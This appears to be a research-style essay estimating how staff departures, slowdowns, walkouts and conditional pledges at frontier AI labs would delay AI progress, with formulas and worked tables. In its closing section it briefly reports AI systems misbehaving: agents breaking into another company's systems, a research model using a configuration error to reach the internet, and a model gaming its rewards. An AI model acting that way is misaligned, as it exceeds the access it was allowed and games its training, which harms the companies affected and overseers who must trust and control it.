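To estimate q, it helps to combine the two sources of progress into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows fivefold in a year and better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3.5, effective compute grows 17.5-fold. Since the two factors multiply, their shares have to be measured in logarithms:

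q = ln(algorithmic progress) / (ln(algorithmic progress) + ln(growth in training compute))

With these numbers, q is 1.25/(1.25 + 1.61), or 44 per cent. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, although few labs have disclosed theirs since 2024. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more:

| Algorithmic progress per year | What the figure is | q if training compute grows fivefold |
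| --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | Low end of Ho's 80 per cent range | 30% |
| 3-fold | Estimate for initial training only, 2012–2023 | 41% |
| 3.5-fold | Estimate for the whole training process | 44% |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess for the whole training process | 59% |
| 50-fold | High end of Ho's 80 per cent range | 71% |

In 2025 Amodei guessed that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. That gives a q of 46 per cent.

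*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) finds much faster progress, 16- to 60-fold a year. But it measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. A developer who is catching up knows that the goal is achievable and can often learn from the leader's methods or outputs, so the figure overstates progress for a lab trying to go beyond existing capabilities.

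*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes 46 per cent of the growth in models' time horizons (the length of task a model can complete half the time) to software, which supports a q just below one half. This figure and the 3.5-fold estimate both come from Whitfill and colleagues' 2025 work on how slower compute growth would affect AI progress, so they are better treated as one piece of evidence.

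Ho acknowledges that all these estimates are weak. They usually rely on a few dozen models whose training compute is partly guesswork, and benchmark scores can rise faster than real usefulness. One of his papers assumed that every lab has equally good software at any given time. Whitfill showed that if this is false, progress could be up to nine times slower than the paper estimated.

A high q may also exaggerate what current researchers contribute. In the comparison of the transformer with older designs, most of the gain came from switching to the transformer and from balancing model size and data better. Both innovations help more as training runs grow, so a lab that keeps adding chips gets more out of these old ideas without finding new ones. It would continue to do so for a while if many of its researchers left.

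Counting growth in compute as though it needed no people biases q in the other direction, so q understates how much the lab depends on its staff as a whole. Engineers have to make a hundred thousand chips work together, find the faulty ones and keep a run from failing after two months. A lab that lost those engineers might be unable to use the chips it had already bought. For losses among researchers who work on methods, q is about right, but a mass walkout that included the infrastructure staff would do more harm than the formula implies.

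The growth of compute may also slow. If training compute grew 3.3-fold a year, the rate at which the world's stock of AI chips has been growing, algorithmic progress of 3.5- to 10-fold a year would make q 0.51 to 0.66. A range of 0.4 to 0.6 for q seems fair for now. If a is a third, a lab with a net loss of 1 per cent of its research labour would then slow by 0.13 to 0.2 per cent.

### Whether AI agents make researchers matter less

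These estimates mostly describe labs before AI systems did much research themselves. If an AI agent can do everything a researcher does, each extra copy makes humans a smaller share of the workforce, so their departures matter less. If agents can do only some of the work, human departures may matter more.

The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes both possibilities, because all its research tasks need doing and only people can do some of them. Each researcher matters more when the lab runs more agents, but less when the agents can do more of the tasks. Suppose that agents can do half the tasks and supply as much labour as the human researchers do. Losing 1 per cent of the humans then reduces the lab's combined research labour by 0.5 per cent. If the lab runs ten times as many agents and they still can't do the other half of the tasks, the reduction is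 0.81 per cent, because people have become the bottleneck. If the agents then learn to do four fifths of the tasks, it falls to 0.31 per cent. These figures use the paper's elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61, and leave out experimental compute.

OpenAI and Anthropic both report using AI for more of their research and development. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, though the significance of that growth is hard to judge without the starting share. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also divided its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it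 said that Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

All these figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. Progress also doesn't rise in proportion to the amount of code written. Anthropic's staff estimate that Claude has raised their productivity about fourfold, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. They cite a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. Even if people did become four times as productive at their tasks, research effort would rise less than fourfold because it also depends on compute.

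There is less independent evidence, and it is less favorable to the agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two results can't establish a general rule, but they fit the model's middle case, in which agents do a large part of the work but a lab still needs people to finish it.

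Ho expects agents to make good judgement more valuable. When code takes little effort to write, a lab has far more experiments ready to run than chips to run them on, and a researcher who can pick the right ones saves more compute than before. Losing such a researcher would then hurt the lab more, while losing someone who mainly writes code would become easier to absorb.

Researchers may not keep their advantage in judgement, though. Anthropic compared research decisions made by its staff with those made by Claude, and reported that Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Anthropic was able to score these decisions, but the choice of what a lab should work on next year is much harder to score. Models are also uneven at execution. In lab tests, they beat people who have 8 to 40 hours on well-defined optimisation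 problems but often fail at complex debugging.

Departures in one year also affect a lab's speed the next year, because a lab that has fallen behind has weaker agents to help it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for this feedback to accelerate progress without more people or chips, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, would have to raise research productivity by 15 per cent. Their rough estimate for the period since early 2025 is 9 per cent at most. In their model, a lab that loses six months stays six months behind if its people and chips stay constant afterwards. The resulting gap in capability shrinks over time if the feedback is below the threshold, because progress slows, and widens every year if the feedback is above it.

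## Whether a slower lab means a slower frontier

If departures slow one lab while a rival is about to release an equally good model, progress in the best available AI hardly slows. The formula accounts for this with pass-through, f, the share of a lab's slowdown that shows up in the best available AI. Pass-through depends on how close the nearest rival is and where the departing researchers go.

Suppose a lab is two months ahead of its nearest rival, and departures delay its next model by one month. The lab still finishes first, so the frontier also slips by one month, and f, the share of the lab's delay that passes to the frontier, is 1. If the departures instead delay the model by four months, the rival finishes first, two months after the lab would have. The frontier then slips by only two months, and f is 0.5.

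The departures may also change the rival's speed. It gains time if it hires some of the leavers, and loses time if it had been copying the leader. In general:

Frontier delay = the smaller of (the lab's delay) and (the gap − time the rival gains + time the rival loses)

In the four-month case, if the researchers who leave speed up a rival by one month, the frontier's delay falls to one month and f falls to 0.25. If they speed it up by three months, the rival finishes a month before the leader would have without the departures, and f is −0.25. If the rival relies so much on learning from the leader that the leader's slowdown delays it by two months, it finishes four months after the leader's original date, and f is 1.

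The example assumes that everyone knows who is ahead, but labs train their models in secret. For a delay that is short compared with the usual gaps between labs, f is the probability that the delayed lab would otherwise have got there first. If three labs have equal chances, delaying one by a week delays the frontier by a third of a week on average, because two times in three another lab would have got there first anyway.

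### How close the rivals are

Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models then led in turn up to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks.

This makes the race between companies look closer than it was, because many of those models overtook a model from the same company. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI took the lead from Anthropic in September 2024 and held it until the end of June 2026, except for about six weeks. Google led for three weeks in the spring of 2025 and for three more that November and December.

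But by June 2026 OpenAI's lead was tiny. Its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3. The table converts each company's gap from that score into months at 14 points a year, the pace Epoch AI has measured at the frontier since September 2024.

| Company | Best-scoring model | Score | Months behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.2 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 5.8 |
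| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 6.9 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7.3 |

Anthropic was about a week behind on this measure, but it released Claude Fable 5 nearly seven weeks after GPT-5.5 Pro. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that gaps in months depend on the method because models arrive at intervals. Counting from the frontier model just above the follower's score gives a shorter gap than counting from the one just below. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines to both sides and compare those. The index also omits models that a company keeps to itself or limits to selected customers, so Anthropic may have been ahead internally.

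If a rival is less than two months behind, departures that delay the leader by six months would delay the frontier by two at most, so f, the share of a lab's delay that passes to the frontier, is at most a third. For small delays, f is about a third if three labs are evenly matched and perhaps 0.7 for a clear favourite. For a lab well behind the frontier, f is close to zero.

A close follower can also make the leader hurry. Nolan (2025) reports in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* that Altman said he would bring forward some of OpenAI's releases after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a surprisingly strong model in January 2025. Departures that let a rival catch up might have the same effect, though releasing a finished model sooner doesn't mean that research has sped up.

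### When all the American labs slow together

If departures slow every leading American lab, the nearest rivals are Chinese companies and the makers of open-weight models (models anyone can download and run), two groups that mostly overlap. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, and Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap may reach nine months.

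Estimates for open-weight models vary more. Epoch AI puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index, though at 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag on cyber capabilities alone at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show. It cautions that the outside hosting services testers use to keep their questions private may run the open models badly and so exaggerate the gap.

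If the lab's pace halved, as in Coelho's question, it would lose six months of progress over a year. If its nearest outside rival is seven months behind, the frontier is delayed by the full six months and f is 1. If the rival is only four months behind, the frontier is delayed by four months and f is 0.67. Amodei applies the same limit to deliberate slowing. In his view, quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow by more than their lead.

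But that assumes the followers keep their speed, and they may not. Anthropic claims that Chinese labs have stayed close partly through large-scale distillation, training their own models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the claim, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also judges distillation the most promising way for a lab with little compute to keep up, and guesses that it narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold. A follower that caught up would have no better model to train on. 80,000 Hours says the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, so Chinese labs would probably slow before they took the lead. The American labs' lead in months is therefore a cautious estimate of how much a delay at those labs would delay the frontier.

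### Where the leavers go

When a researcher joins a rival frontier lab, the total research labour at the frontier stays roughly the same. The two labs together lose only the time the researcher spends serving notice, waiting out a non-compete clause or learning the new job. They may gain overall if the new lab has more chips for each researcher, or if the newcomer stops it repeating experiments that have already failed elsewhere. As with the stock analysts who changed banks, much depends on how strong the new employer is. A move from the leader to a lab five months behind removes labour from the frontier until that lab catches up.

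Moves to Chinese labs seem uncommon. Qian cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, and 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese labs have fewer chips and pay roughly an eighth as much.

When researchers leave a lab to start a company, frontier labour falls at first, because they have to raise money, rent chips and build training software before they can do frontier research. If the company never gets that far, the loss lasts until they go back to a frontier lab. If it does, frontier labour may be higher than before, because the company attracts investors and staff who would not have gone to the old lab.

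Researchers who leave for safety or academic work no longer add to frontier labour, but their work can still make those who remain more productive. Training on human feedback began partly as safety research, and it made language models much easier to sell. Academics have far fewer chips but can publish, and researchers at the big labs still read the academic literature. People who move into industry publish less, so those who move the other way would probably publish more, although Akcigit and colleagues didn't measure such moves.

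Frontier labour falls most when a researcher leaves the field altogether, because no rival gets their work or their knowledge. As with any departure, higher pay will still attract people who replace part of the lost labour.

### What leavers carry in their heads

A lab can guard its code, but a researcher who leaves still remembers which ideas worked. Although confidentiality law forbids passing on trade secrets, it is much harder to stop someone from steering a new team away from a method they have seen fail, perhaps without saying why. This could save a rival a lot of compute, since most research compute goes to experiments rather than final training runs.

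*Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how knowledge of a lab's methods spreads when researchers gossip, change jobs, or reconstruct a rival's methods from public information. It also suggests a "four minute mile" effect, in which other labs put effort into something once they learn it is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs followed within months, and some used several times less compute.

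Neither example required anyone to change jobs. A researcher who leaves can help a rival catch up even sooner, because the rival may get the knowledge before the leader releases its model. If a training run takes three months, a rival that learns a method on release day is at least three months behind, even if it understands the method at once. A rival that hired someone from the project two months before the release could be one month behind.

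Economists who study innovation think spillovers between firms are large, according to Epoch AI, but there is little evidence on how much one researcher brings to a new AI lab. The studies of analysts and inventors suggest that the amount depends partly on whether former collaborators move too. Knowledge also flows towards the leaders, who hire from smaller labs and universities. The Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't copy everything they need.

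### The case of Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded a competitor, Anthropic, in 2021. Three years later, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long run at the top of Epoch AI's index.

The index gives only a rough upper limit on how much this directly sped up the frontier. OpenAI's o1-mini overtook Anthropic's best model in September 2024, about six and a half months after Claude 3 Opus appeared. If OpenAI would have released o1-mini on the same date anyway, Anthropic's models brought that level of capability forward by at most six and a half months. No Anthropic model topped the index again before the end of June 2026, so any later effect would have to come through pressure on rivals or through models the index doesn't score.

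In 2023 a commenter on an AI safety forum guessed that, over the previous nine months alone, Anthropic's existence had brought transformative AI three to five months closer. The commenter argued that OpenAI had no other close rival and could have released ChatGPT and GPT-4 later if it had not feared being overtaken. The commenter expected the effect to compound, since the earlier releases also brought in money and talent sooner.

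That estimate rests on a guess that OpenAI would have released both products later without Anthropic, and the commenter offered no evidence from inside OpenAI. The person they were debating replied that releasing a product some months earlier is very different from bringing transformative AI forward by the same amount. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, its research would have continued, and the companies already working on AI had enough money to continue at nearly full speed. GPT-4 would have impressed investors just as much when it came out. Policymakers would also have noticed AI later, which matters to anyone who hopes regulation will slow it down.

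The same person doubted that the effect would compound. If the demonstrations that attract investors were going to happen anyway, moving them all forward by three months should bring the final result forward by at most three months. Anthropic probably sped up the frontier somewhat, but the figure of three to five months is only one person's impression.

Anthropic has also reduced how much later departures from OpenAI can slow the frontier. In 2023 OpenAI was almost a year ahead of the next lab on Epoch AI's index, so a delay of many months at OpenAI would have delayed the frontier by just as long. By mid-2026 Anthropic was less than two months behind.

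### Whether worried staff should leave

Some people at frontier labs think the work may end in catastrophe but disagree about whether to resign. Steven Adler, who had led safety work at OpenAI, left in late 2024 and described the race as "a really bad equilibrium" in which even a careful lab has to speed up because others cut corners (Nolan). If he is right, leaving one lab does little by itself to slow the frontier. His public statement, which asked the labs to be candid about what regulation they need, might still have some effect.

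Those in favour of leaving argue that an exit removes labour and sends a signal. If talented people come to see building AI as shameful, fewer will join, and society will get more time to prepare. A resignation that deterred fifty recruits would remove far more labour than the leaver supplied. Their best example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and later co-wrote *AI 2027*. One forum user thinks Kokotajlo did more good by quitting than he could have by staying. They also point out that safety staff may unintentionally speed up AI development, as they did with training on human feedback.

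Well-publicised resignations have not visibly stopped people from joining AI labs. Anthropic has kept growing very fast, although it might have grown even faster without the resignations. Critics worry that the race could speed up if everyone becomes alarmed and nobody coordinates.

One critic of quitting expects the average replacement to be slightly less competent and much less aware of the risks. On this view, if many cautious people leave, the lab hardly slows but becomes less willing to disclose accidents or support regulation. As an illustration, the critic suggested that departures might slow things down by 1 per cent while making the field 10 per cent less aware of the danger. The 1 per cent is probably too high, because with the values of *a* and q estimated earlier, slowing the frontier by that much would take a net loss of about 5 to 8 per cent of research labour across all the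 leading labs combined.

Departures from OpenAI offer some evidence for this view. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had gone. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on how to control such systems, said when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But the change Leike described helped cause his own departure, so the exits can't fully explain it. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement of 2026 is better evidence for staying, because much of its force came from the fact that its signatories still worked at the labs.

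A worried employee could quit and put the same effort into campaigning against the lab from outside. Whether that works better than staying depends on whether the lab's leaders still listen to them. Nobody has measured how much a cautious employee changes a lab's decisions, or how many recruits a resignation deters. The effect of losing their labour is easier to judge. It is small for someone who builds capabilities and leaves the field, and close to zero for someone who did only safety work, so a safety researcher's case for quitting rests almost entirely on the signal that resigning sends.

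One OpenAI researcher in the forum discussion has tried to avoid the choice by staying but declining many opportunities to work on making training on human feedback more effective. The critic of quitting doubts that this can work for safety researchers in general, because future safety methods will probably also make models more capable, and people who avoid all such work will have little say in how safe the models are.

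## Worked estimates, from ten departures to a mass walkout

The formula for a lab's slowdown uses the leavers' share of research output (s), the fractions of the loss that new hires (h) and remaining colleagues (c) make up, the elasticity (a), and the algorithmic share of progress (q). The calculations below start with h and c each at 0.3, a at 0.4 and q at 0.5. These assumed values are reasonable for ordinary leavers, but some fit badly when the leavers are the lab's best people.

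### Ten people leave

Suppose ten people leave a research staff of 1,000 on 1 January. If everybody contributes equally, s is 1 per cent. New hires restore 30 per cent of that over the year, which leaves 0.7 per cent, and colleagues restore 30 per cent of the remainder, which leaves 0.49 per cent. Raising 0.9951 to the power 0.4 gives 0.998, so algorithmic progress slows by 0.2 per cent. Half of the lab's progress is algorithmic, so the lab as a whole slows by 0.1 per cent and loses about nine hours of progress over the year.

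The next table repeats these steps for the ten most productive people, first with lognormal output (σ = 1) and then with the 80/20 Pareto distribution.

| | Equal output | Lognormal | 80/20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of output lost (s) | 1% | 9.2% | 53% |
| Net loss after hiring and cover | 0.49% | 4.5% | 26% |
| Fall in speed of algorithmic progress | 0.20% | 1.8% | 11% |
| Fall in the lab's pace | 0.10% | 0.91% | 5.7% |
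| Days lost in a year | 0.4 | 3.3 | 21 |

A lab that loses 3.3 days is, on 31 December, where it would otherwise have been on 28 December. If three evenly matched labs are racing, the loss delays the frontier by about a third of that, or roughly one day.

To see which input matters most, take the lognormal case and change one number at a time:

| Input | Range | Days lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s, from equal output to 80/20 | 1% to 53% | 0.4 to 21 |
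| s, as far as the evidence supports | 5% to 25% | 1.8 to 9.3 |
| c | 0.5 to −0.2 | 2.4 to 5.8 |
| h | 0.5 to 0 | 2.4 to 4.8 |
| a | 0.2 to 0.5 | 1.7 to 4.2 |
| q | 0.4 to 0.6 | 2.7 to 4.0 |

The leavers' share of the work affects the estimates far more than any other input, even without the extreme Pareto figure. It is also the input outsiders know least about.

But changing one number at a time is misleading, because s, h and c move together. Ten average recruits restore about 0.5 per cent of the lab's output in their first year, so h is about 0.06 for the top ten in the lognormal case. Colleagues can probably restore very little of the top ten's work either. With c at zero, the loss rises from 3.3 days to about six and a half. In the 80/20 case it rises from 21 days to 47. For ten ordinary researchers, h is nearer 0.5 and the loss falls to about six hours.

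If a rival poaches ten people who did 3.4 per cent of a lab's work, and h is 0.15 and c is 0.3, the lab loses about a day and a half.

### If quality can't be replaced by quantity

Setting the elasticity a to 0.4 assumes that the remaining researchers make good use of the chips the leavers no longer need. If the leavers were the only people who could tell which experiments were worth running, progress will fall almost in proportion to the lost output, and a is close to 1.

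Raising a to 1, with everything else unchanged, increases the loss in the lognormal case from 3.3 days to about eight. But someone who believes that no number of good researchers can replace a great one should also set h and c to zero. The slowdown is then q × s, which is 17 days in the lognormal case and 97 days in the 80/20 case.

The lab also can't avoid the slowdown by hiring many more researchers, because some research has to happen in sequence. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of a robot factory, where productivity won't double in ten minutes however many engineers join, because they need time to find improvements and put them into practice. Still, 17 days is an extreme figure for losing ten people out of 1,000. It requires that none of the other 990 can do any part of the ten's work, even though many of them have watched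 the ten choose experiments for years.

### Ten people stay but work at half speed

A researcher can contribute less to building capabilities without resigning, for instance by going part-time, spending half the week interviewing candidates, or moving to safety work. Managers also reassign people. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring, and some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security. These moves left the company with less labour for building capabilities for a time.

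If ten people work at half speed instead of leaving, the lab loses half as much output, so s halves. In the lognormal case, it falls from 9.2 to 4.6 per cent. With h and c still at 0.3, the lab loses 1.7 days.

But h probably won't stay at 0.3, because no vacancy opens and a lab that hires towards a fixed headcount won't recruit anyone extra. If h is zero, the lab loses 2.4 days. Colleagues may also fail to notice that work is going undone, or assume that its owner will get to it. If c is zero too, the lab loses 3.4 days, about what it would lose if the same ten people left and h and c were both 0.3. The losses are similar because hiring and cover at those rates make up just over half of the work lost when someone leaves, and a colleague working at half speed still does half of theirs.

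That comparison somewhat understates what the person who stays contributes. They can still answer questions and warn colleagues off a method that has already failed, and a sensible person with half the time drops the least useful tasks first. When one of the very best researchers works at half speed, the lab loses only about half as much as if they had left, because hiring hardly replaces them.

### How many must leave to halve the pace

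Coelho asked how many departures would halve the lab's pace, but there may be no such number. With q at 0.44, the lab would keep 56 per cent of its pace even if algorithmic progress stopped completely, a 1.8-fold slowdown, as long as someone kept the ever larger training runs going.

The question has an answer only if q is higher. A reader can set q to 1 if they care only about the pace of new methods, or if they expect the leavers to include the engineers who keep the chips working, since growth in compute is of no use without them. If nobody replaces the leavers or covers for them, the share of research output that must be lost is 1 − 0.5^(1/a), which is 82 per cent when a is 0.4. Under 80/20, the top quarter of the staff produce that share of the output.

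When half or more of the output goes, a may be as high as 0.8, which changes the answer enormously. For the 10,000 researchers Coelho suggested, the numbers who must leave are:

| | a = 0.4 | a = 0.8 | a = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of output that must go | 82% | 58% | 50% |
| Equal output | 8,200 people | 5,800 | 5,000 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 4,700 | 2,100 | 1,600 |
| 80/20 | 2,500 | 200 | 70 |

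The figures at the bottom right are not very reliable, because they depend on the far end of the Pareto curve, where the values for a real group of 10,000 would usually be lower than the formula gives. The lognormal row fits the evidence on scientists and pay much better, and it gives an answer in the thousands.

Coelho also let the labs hire replacements at once. If h were 0.2, a fair guess for the labs as a group, losing every researcher would produce a net loss of 80 per cent, and the labs would still work at slightly more than half their former pace when a is 0.4. That result is absurd, because an empty lab has nobody to choose the recruits or teach them. A value of h measured on small departures can't hold for very large ones.

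### A guess of 25 to 1,000

One forum user answered the question with a range of 25 to 1,000 people, with 75 per cent confidence, and thought 25 to 250 was the most likely part of that range. After reading that about 50 senior people had left OpenAI, the user raised the bottom of the range to 100. The user called the estimate uninformed but set out the steps behind it, so readers can see where it goes wrong.

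The first step was to add up the staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and roughly double the total to allow for growth, which gave 25,000 people. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes LinkedIn headcounts for 28 July 2026 that add up to 26,259, close to the estimate. But both totals include sales, legal and finance staff, and the user knowingly counted everyone as a researcher.

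Next, the user supposed that the top 1 to 10 per cent of researchers do far more than the rest. The evidence was "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer. It lists its eight authors as equal contributors, and several of them later founded companies. Fame after a great success is weak evidence of how a lab's daily work is divided, because many other teams worked just as hard on ideas that failed and got little recognition.

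The weakest step is the last, where the user judged that losing 100 of the top 250 people would halve the pace. That estimate allowed for replacement but left out compute. One hundred people are 0.4 per cent of 25,000. They do about 5 per cent of the work if output is lognormal and 46 per cent if it follows the 80/20 curve. Even if nobody replaced them or covered their work, the labs would slow by 1 per cent in the first case and 11 per cent in the second (a = 0.4, q = 0.5). Losing 1,000 people would slow them by 5 and 17 per cent respectively. One hundred departures come close to halving the pace only if output follows the 80/20 curve, all progress is algorithmic, the remaining staff gain nothing from spare chips, and nobody replaces the leavers.

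### When many stop at once

When several labs lose many researchers at once, the losses are harder to absorb than the same number of scattered departures, because labs that are all short of staff can't fill their vacancies by hiring from each other.

A temporary stoppage leaves even less time to hire. If a lab needs three months to fill a post, a three-month stoppage ends before the first replacement starts, so h is zero. In a six-month stoppage, the replacement works for three months at about a quarter of full speed on average, so h is about 0.1.

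Colleagues also make up for less of the lost work, because some of the people who would have covered it are away themselves. People who work together tend to talk each other into the same opinions, so whole teams may stop work at once.

Rivals make up less of the lost progress because they have slowed too. Frontier progress is then set back by the full shared delay, unless a lab outside the group has time to catch up.

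Suppose a randomly chosen 10 per cent of researchers at each of three evenly matched labs stop work for six months. With h at 0.1 and c at 0.2, the frontier loses 2.7 days. If only one lab is affected and c is 0.3, that lab loses 2.3 days and the frontier loses 0.8 days. Coordinating across all three labs makes the frontier delay about three and a half times as long but takes three times as many people, so the delay per person is about the same.

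Coordination matters much more when the delays are long, because it raises the limit on the frontier's delay from one lab's lead of two months or less to the whole group's lead of perhaps four to seven months.

The effect of a mass walkout is much harder to estimate. If half the researchers at every leading lab stopped for six months, with h and c both at 0.1, the frontier would lose 17 days with a at 0.4 and 31 with a at 0.8. Both figures assume that the walkout doesn't disrupt the growth in compute. A walkout of that size, which much of OpenAI's staff threatened in November 2023, would surely include many of the people who run the training clusters, so the real loss could be twice as large or more.

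### The conditional pledge

*Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race* proposes a conditional pledge that aims to solve the problem that no researcher wants to walk out alone. The pledge would take effect once N employees at each frontier lab had signed, and they would then stop work for at least K months. The post doesn't specify N or K, and its author was looking for someone else to run the scheme.

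The first step would be a survey asking lab employees whether they would sign any version of the pledge. If enough said yes, a website would collect pledges under real names, with proof of employment. It would keep the names secret and publish only a count for each lab, with a letter in place of the lab's name. The names of those who signed would become public when the last lab reached N. Anyone who left their lab before then would be expected to withdraw.

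The list of labs includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Since every one of them has to reach N, the least willing workforce can block the pledge. That workforce may well be at a Chinese lab, where researchers could face government scrutiny as well as losing their jobs. Leaving out the Chinese labs would make the pledge easier to trigger but limit how long a stoppage could usefully last. A commenter on the post similarly argued that a year-long pause would need xAI's staff to join, because the commenter expected the less trusted labs to be two to five months behind the leader.

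A fixed N is also a larger share of some labs' staff than of others'. By the LinkedIn counts, 100 people are 1.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff and about 1 per cent of OpenAI's. A threshold set as a share of each lab's technical staff would better indicate how much work would stop.

The survey faces serious practical obstacles. The organisers would have to confirm where people work without their employers finding out, and the author doubts that anyone can verify a work email address without some risk. The survey would probably need approval from a research ethics board, and therefore a university or similar partner. Pledgers could be fired, and some could lose their visas as a result.

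The author hopes the pledge would influence governments even if it never took effect, because a public count would show how many researchers were willing to make sacrifices to slow down. The post also argues that a failed pledge would strengthen the case for regulation by showing that researchers won't act on their own. But a failed pledge might equally persuade governments that researchers aren't very worried. Either way, the direct effect on research would be modest. If 3 per cent of the researchers at all the leading labs stopped for three months, with h at zero and c at 0.3, the frontier would lose less than half a day.

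### What "Pacing the Frontier" commits people to

Far more people have signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which requires much less of them. One copy of the statement lists 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, and more signed later. Signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the statement, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

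The statement warns that automated AI research could speed up beyond anyone's ability to control the results, and it calls on the US government to back an international effort on tools for a slowdown. It doesn't call for a slowdown now, and no signatory promises to stop work, refuse a project or resign under any circumstances. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and they would be very unlikely to endorse a strike threat.

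The signatories also disagree about what should follow. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", while another OpenAI signatory, quoted by thezvi, is "not in favor of stopping". It would be a mistake to assume they would all join a walkout.

On the evening of 28 July, the signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's, or about 4 per cent of the three labs' combined staff. If they did 4 per cent of the research and all stopped work for six months, frontier progress would be delayed by about one day (h = 0.1, c = 0.2).

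That is probably too low, because the statement attracted many senior people and presumably few from sales or finance. At the other extreme, suppose that all 1,095 were researchers, that the three labs together had 10,000 researchers, and that the signatories were the most productive of these. They would do about 41 per cent of the work, and if nobody covered for them, the frontier would lose about 15 days.

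Many of them might not go that far. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on 28 July, when 267 of the 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, had withheld their names. People who preferred to stay anonymous when signing so mild a request will be hard to recruit for a pledge that ends by publishing everybody's name.

### The labs' own pauses

We can compare these estimates with August and September 2026, when the labs slowed themselves. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. The company held back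 its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

In September, OpenAI paused again after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days and covered reinforcement learning and internal use of the company's frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Researchers may therefore have lost some of their AI assistance as well as their training runs.

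Anthropic stopped its riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks a model practises on) for several weeks over the summer. Earlier in the year, it froze changes to all its production environments for about a month, and threw away three days of training on one model after the model began gaming its rewards. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* describes the summer pause as plausibly a lot more expensive than the company's other pause, on cybersecurity tests.

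A lab that stops completely for two weeks loses 14 days. With the starting values of h, c, a and q, a lab of 1,000 would lose the same amount in a year through departures if the people who left had done 37 per cent of its research. That means 370 people chosen at random, or about the top 90 if output is lognormal. If recruits and colleagues can do little to replace stars, as seems likely, losing about 30 of the top people would be enough.

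OpenAI's first pause must have delayed it by less than 14 days, because smaller training runs and other research continued, and researchers could prepare experiments to run afterwards. If the delay was seven days, it was equivalent to losing 190 average researchers for a year. So a short pause ordered by management can easily set a lab back more than the resignation of ten excellent people, which delays it by three to seven days on these assumptions.

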